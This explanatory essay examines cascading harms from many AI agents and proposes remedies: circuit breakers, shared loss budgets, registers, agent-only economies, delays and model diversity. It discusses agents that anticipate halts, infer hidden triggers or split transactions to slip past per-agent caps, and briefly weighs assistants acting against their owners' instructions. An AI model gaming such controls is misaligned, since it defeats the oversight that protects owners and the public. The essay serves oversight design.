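Suppose 500 families each use one pack of a medicine a month, and the local pharmacies have 1,000 packs. A false rumour of a shortage spreads. Every family has told its AI assistant to make sure the medicine doesn't run out, so each assistant orders three packs. The first 333 families get their orders, and almost all the others get none. By doing what their owners asked, the assistants have caused a real shortage.

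An assistant that cared about other families would order one pack. That would leave two more for other people, but its own family might have nothing next month if the other assistants kept ordering three. For every family to get at least one pack, half of the assistants must order one instead of three, because 250 orders of three and 250 orders of one use up exactly 1,000 packs. If only a few do this, they help little, and their owners may run out and switch to an assistant that orders three.

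The similarity between agents that makes shared mistakes dangerous could also help here. If one company's model runs most of the assistants, that company can make all of them considerate at once, and a family that wants a greedier one has fewer alternatives. An agent might also reason that its copies will probably decide as it does, so its own restraint is evidence that they will hold back too. Hammond and colleagues list this kind of "evidential reasoning" as a research direction for reducing conflict between agents.

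But if the rumour was true, the considerate assistants have all failed their families, acting on a guess and against clear instructions. An assistant also knows much more about its own family than about the others, so it can't tell which of the other 499 has a seriously ill child and needs three packs.

The assistant could instead explain the situation and let the family decide. This keeps people in control and would catch orders nobody really wanted, such as a sale that speeds up for no good reason. It wouldn't solve the shortage, because many well-informed parents would still choose three packs.

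A limit of one pack per family would solve the problem, even with perfectly obedient assistants. It applies equally to all families, so nobody gains by switching to a greedier assistant, and it works even if some assistants misjudge the rumour. Critch and Russell similarly write that when many agents together cause harm, the agents need new norms of behaviour to steer them away from it.

An agent's own judgement is therefore most useful when it loses little by holding back, such as when it checks a rumour or asks before selling into a thin market. If restraint means giving up a lot, good values protect other people only if most agents share them, and a common rule is more dependable. The pharmacies can enforce such a rule because they see every order for their stock. In an open environment, there may be nobody who can see what all the agents are doing and enforce a rule.

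## Could circuit breakers be built for general AI agents?

A pharmacy can ration its stock and an exchange can halt its trading because each controls the place where the activity happens. Many general AI agents don't act in one shared place, so they could be less prone to cascades than trading programs but harder to halt.

"Circuit breaker" here means a rule that automatically halts or limits many agents at once. AI researchers also use the term for an unrelated training technique that interrupts a single model when it starts to produce harmful output.

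### What a breaker needs

The US price bands and pauses for individual shares depend on six things:

1. A quantity to measure, which is the share's price.
2. A threshold, such as 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes.
3. A place through which all the activity passes. US exchanges all apply the same bands.
4. An authority that can halt the activity. When the listing exchange pauses a share, the others must stop too.
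5. A harmless resting state. During a pause, investors still own the same shares and cash.
6. A way to restart, which is an auction.

General agents would need a substitute for each, and the candidates vary with the task.

| Agent's task | What a breaker could measure | Where the activity passes | If the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking travel | Requests per available room or seat | Booking sites | Usually harmless, though a reservation may lapse |
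| Buying supplies | Value of orders per minute | Marketplaces, payment networks | Usually harmless unless the goods are urgent |
| Negotiating | Offers per minute | Often nowhere in common | Harmless until a deadline passes |
| Writing code | Changes per hour | Code repositories | Harmless before release, risky halfway through an update |
| Running services | Server load, failed requests | Cloud providers, in part | Often harmful |

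The fullest proposal is in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). It suggests monitoring for sudden increases in how often agents interact, for one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and for agents creating new tools at an unusual rate.

Thresholds for these measures would be hard to set. Stock exchanges have decades of price records, but agents have little history, and their numbers are changing fast. AI Frontiers cites a report by the internet company Cloudflare that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700%, or about eighteenfold. After such a rise, a limit set at three times the earlier level of traffic would block most ordinary activity. A limit based on a recent average would adjust to this growth, but it would share the weakness of the price bands for shares, which move down with a steadily falling price.

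Payment networks are a promising place to put a breaker for purchases. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets the shop and the banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. Most websites have no such signal. According to *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), site owners increasingly block automated visitors or use puzzles to keep them out, which also stops useful agents. The paper proposes that each site publish a file listing what agents may do there. Such a file would help well-behaved agents but couldn't stop one that ignored it.

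Nobody has the authority to halt a cascade that crosses several platforms. Reid and colleagues note that the components of such a halt are well understood, but no standards body has brought platform operators together to assemble them. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if the halt itself caused losses.

A halt also has to reach the agents. In one example, a buyer cuts an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checks its limit only at the start, so it completes a deal above the new limit. Agents that delegate work are harder to stop, because halting one leaves its helpers running unless somebody has kept track of them.

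Restarting after a halt can also be dangerous. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes electricity companies that each switch on their customers' devices when demand is lowest. If they all choose 2 a.m., the devices create a surge. A breaker could cause a similar surge when it lets devices restart. Suppose it holds back 100,000 car chargers that draw 7 kilowatts each. Restarting them all at once raises demand by 700 megawatts, whereas restarting them evenly over 20 minutes adds only 35 megawatts a minute. A stock exchange avoids this problem by reopening with an auction that matches buyers with sellers, but chargers have no counterpart to be matched with.

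### Purchasing agents on one marketplace

A marketplace comes closest to meeting all six requirements. It sees every order, its terms of use can give it the power to pause sales, and during a pause buyers keep their money and sellers keep their goods.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates a simpler version in which one company owns all 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company will accept a total of $250,000 in losses that it couldn't recover by cancelling orders. An alert about rising prices then gives every agent a reason to buy at once.

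Every order stayed within the agents' individual limits, but the company exceeded its total limit in all 300 runs, by an average factor of 2.4. With 1,000 agents and the same total limit, the factor was 48.

An ordinary circuit breaker was set to stop all purchases once losses reached $250,000. Final losses were 1.03 times that limit when the breaker received loss data immediately, and 2.2 times the limit when the data arrived 50 time steps late. The rush lasted 50 steps, so it was nearly over before the delayed breaker stopped purchases.

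The alternative was a shared budget that the system checked before each purchase. The system deducted 52% of each order's value from the budget, an amount the loss on that order should exceed only about one time in 20. A $20,000 order would use $10,400 of the budget, and 24 such orders would use almost all of it. The company loses 25% of an order's value on average, so those 24 orders would cost it an average of $120,000, or 48% of its limit. Losses in the simulation had the same average and never exceeded the limit in any run.

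The budget allowed only 14% of the purchases that agents proposed during the rush. If the price increase was real, many of the refused purchases would have saved the company money. The budget also depends on good estimates. If the supplier went bankrupt and the company recovered nothing, the same 24 orders would cost $480,000, nearly twice the limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler concede that losses with a common cause can exceed what the budget allows for, and treat pricing them as the main unsolved problem.

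A public marketplace would have to divide any such budget among competing owners, which is harder. It could instead use a clearance period, as Reid and colleagues suggest, during which either side can still cancel a transaction. If every purchase takes ten minutes to become final, a breaker that reacts after five minutes can still cancel the first purchases in a rush.

### Agents that keep services running

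Some agents do work that nobody can safely pause. Reid and colleagues mention a trial by the Australian telephone company Telstra in which agents detect a network failure and move critical applications to working hardware. Suppose such an agent has to move 40 applications, which requires far more changes than it usually makes. If a breaker stops the agent after 15 because of this unusual activity, the other 25 stay on failing equipment.

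Chiodo and Müller compare automatic shutoffs for algorithms to the rods that stop a nuclear reaction. A reactor still needs cooling after the rods drop, and although they don't mention this, the comparison holds here too. When an agent that runs a service is shut off, something needs to take over, such as a simpler program that keeps the current settings or staff who can finish the job. Operators could also undo the agent's recent changes to software settings, but they couldn't take back messages it had sent or restore data it had permanently deleted.

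Even the most severe response in *Distributional AGI Safety* pauses only "non-essential" activity. This exempts the Telstra agent, but somebody must decide in advance what is essential, and owners have a reason to want their own agents classified that way. The exempted agents may also be the ones whose mistakes would do the most damage.

Halts may be of little use against irreversible harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two Federal Reserve employees in a personal capacity, models a large group of agents that share one AI model. In the paper's model, no rule for monitoring and halting the agents changes the chance of an eventual irreversible disaster. That result depends heavily on the assumption that monitoring can't intercept the irreversible act, so it wouldn't apply to a purchase held for ten minutes, but it might well apply to a command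 that shuts down a power line.

Where the assumption holds, the remedies have to be in place beforehand. One is to remove an agent's ability to take the dangerous action. Another is to divide agents into groups that can't affect one another. If each failure causes η further failures on average, and η is below 1, one initial failure leads to 1/(1 − η) failures in total, the same formula as for the selling loop of 1987. If η is 1.5, failures multiply without limit. If each agent affects all the others equally, splitting them into two equal, isolated groups prevents half of the knock-on failures and lowers η to 0.75, so one failure leads to four in total. With three groups, η is 0.5 and the total is two.

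Isolation also prevents working systems from taking over for a failed one. Isolating the five cloud providers in the earlier example would keep one failure from overloading the others, but the failed provider's customers couldn't switch to them.

### Registers and licences

Chiodo and Müller want governments to register the riskiest automated systems, recording what each one does, who controls it and where it operates. They would also license developers and operators, who would have to pass a test and could lose the licence after causing harm. They accept that registering every system isn't feasible and that companies would object to revealing trade secrets.

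They argue that partial coverage would still help a lot, because the number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of systems. One hundred systems form 4,950 pairs. If regulators bring ten of the systems under control, the other 90 form 4,005 pairs, or 19% fewer. This calculation treats a pair as safe even if only one member is under control. That is reasonable for two programs in a loop, such as the Amazon booksellers, where either seller could have ended the price rise, but less so when hundreds of agents react to the same news, since stopping one leaves the rest selling. A register entry also mainly helps investigators find out whom to call, and doesn't make a system safe.

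Registering each agent would also be impractical when one person can create many. Reid and colleagues cite research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which had more than 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 identified human owners. That is about 88 agents per owner, so licensing owners looks more manageable.

Chiodo and Müller would also require automatic shutoffs for systems that suddenly become very fast or very large. They suggest that a limit of $1 million in trades a minute could have saved Knight Capital, whose faulty software traded an estimated $29 million a minute by their calculation. But Knight was a large trading firm whose normal business might also have exceeded $1 million a minute, so a useful limit would have to compare each program with its own usual activity.

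### A separate economy for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents their own markets and perhaps their own currency. Agents would pay one another in that currency, and people would control its exchange for ordinary money. That boundary would provide the single place where a circuit breaker could act. If the rules let agents convert at most $1 million an hour, a collapse inside their economy could move no more than that across the boundary each hour. An operator could also stop conversions without stopping the agents.

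Owners of the agents' currency would still lose money in a collapse, and many harms don't involve payments at all. Tomašev and colleagues also concede that a fully sealed economy would be useless, because its value comes from doing things for people outside. No single company can keep the agents' economy separate either, because each would gain by connecting its own agents to the wider economy.

Their later proposal therefore puts controls on every route out of the agent economy and has people check agents' actions before those actions affect the real world. The number of checks could easily become unmanageable. If 1,000 agents each propose one important action an hour and each check takes two minutes, the operator needs at least 34 people reviewing without a break.

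The breaker in this proposal first raises fees or slows particular agents, and pauses the whole system only if necessary. Full activity resumes after somebody has identified the problem and, if needed, contained it. That might take days, whereas CME's pause in 2010 lasted five seconds and ended whether or not anyone understood the crash.

### Limits and liability at the point of access

Simpler limits need no central authority. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation cap how many actions its agents take, how often they use tools and how much they consume in total. These caps help against a single runaway agent. But in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, the individual limits that kept 10 agents safe failed with 50. Individual limits can also be evaded by splitting one large transaction into many small ones. When the researchers tested this with a $1.5 million transfer,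 the individual limits let all of it through, while the shared budget let through $459,000.

Mandatory delays are another option. Reid and colleagues imagine shopping agents that all switch to an energy company when it cuts its price. The company raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move to the next company. A delay between decision and action gives companies and regulators time to respond. However, if every agent waits exactly one hour, they will still all switch at the same time, so the delays should vary.

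In a 2024 article in *The Atlantic*, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", the law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed limiting how long an agent can run or how many actions it can take, much as the internet discards a data packet after a set number of hops. A time limit would stop agents that their owners had forgotten, but a cascade could be over long before the limit took effect.

Someone also has to be responsible for the agents that get through. The Market Access Rule makes brokers responsible for checking the orders they send to an exchange. A similar rule could make marketplaces, cloud providers and payment companies liable for the agents they admit. These businesses are easy to identify and can block an agent immediately. But each sees only its own part of a cascade, where every request may look normal. A business might also refuse agents from small or unfamiliar developers to avoid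 liability.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest instead that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as one entity, as it treats a company. This suits agents that work together, but it would not have suited the Flash Crash, where the programs belonged to competitors and most had nothing in common except the prices they monitored.

### Different models

Spreading agents across different AI models could prevent some cascades, though it would not halt one that had already started. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, adding more agents does not dilute the damage from a fault in the AI model they share, but the damage halves if only half of the agents depend on that AI model.

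The benefit is smaller if different models make the same mistakes. Kim and others, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Regulators could give the models the same simulated emergency and compare what they do, instead of counting suppliers.

### What a halt would cost

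Even an accurate breaker would stop a lot of useful work if cascades are rare. Suppose it checks the agents once a minute and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000, or about once a week. If real cascades happen once every two years, there would be about 100 unnecessary halts for each necessary one, and many people would start to ignore or disable the breaker. Starting with a mild response, such as a short delay, instead of a full stop would make false alarms much easier to tolerate.

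A halt can also push activity elsewhere. In 2010, other exchanges kept trading shares after the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in them. Similarly, a purchasing agent can move to another marketplace in seconds. Over time, agents' owners may choose platforms with fewer controls. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that checks make agents slower and more expensive, and suggests safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. This would help only if customers were willing to pay more for certified agents.

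Some agents may end up beyond any platform's control. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* argues that AI systems able to sustain themselves are inevitable and that no regulation will prevent them. Even if that is right, marketplaces and payment networks could still refuse to deal with such agents, though they would first have to recognise which agents these are.

Finally, agents may act early because they expect a halt, like investors who sell before a circuit breaker closes the market. Similarly, if agents share a budget and orders are filled first come, first served, an agent that expects the budget to run out has reason to buy right away, and perhaps to buy more than its owner needs.

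Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the triggers so that agents can't exploit them. But agents could learn roughly where the triggers are from past halts, and secrecy, like the trade cancellations of 2010, could discourage buyers when they are most needed. It may be better to publish the rule and remove the reward for being first. A marketplace could collect all the orders that arrive during a rush and divide the available goods among the buyers, with a limit for each owner. Owners would then gain nothing from having an agent that ordered a second earlier.
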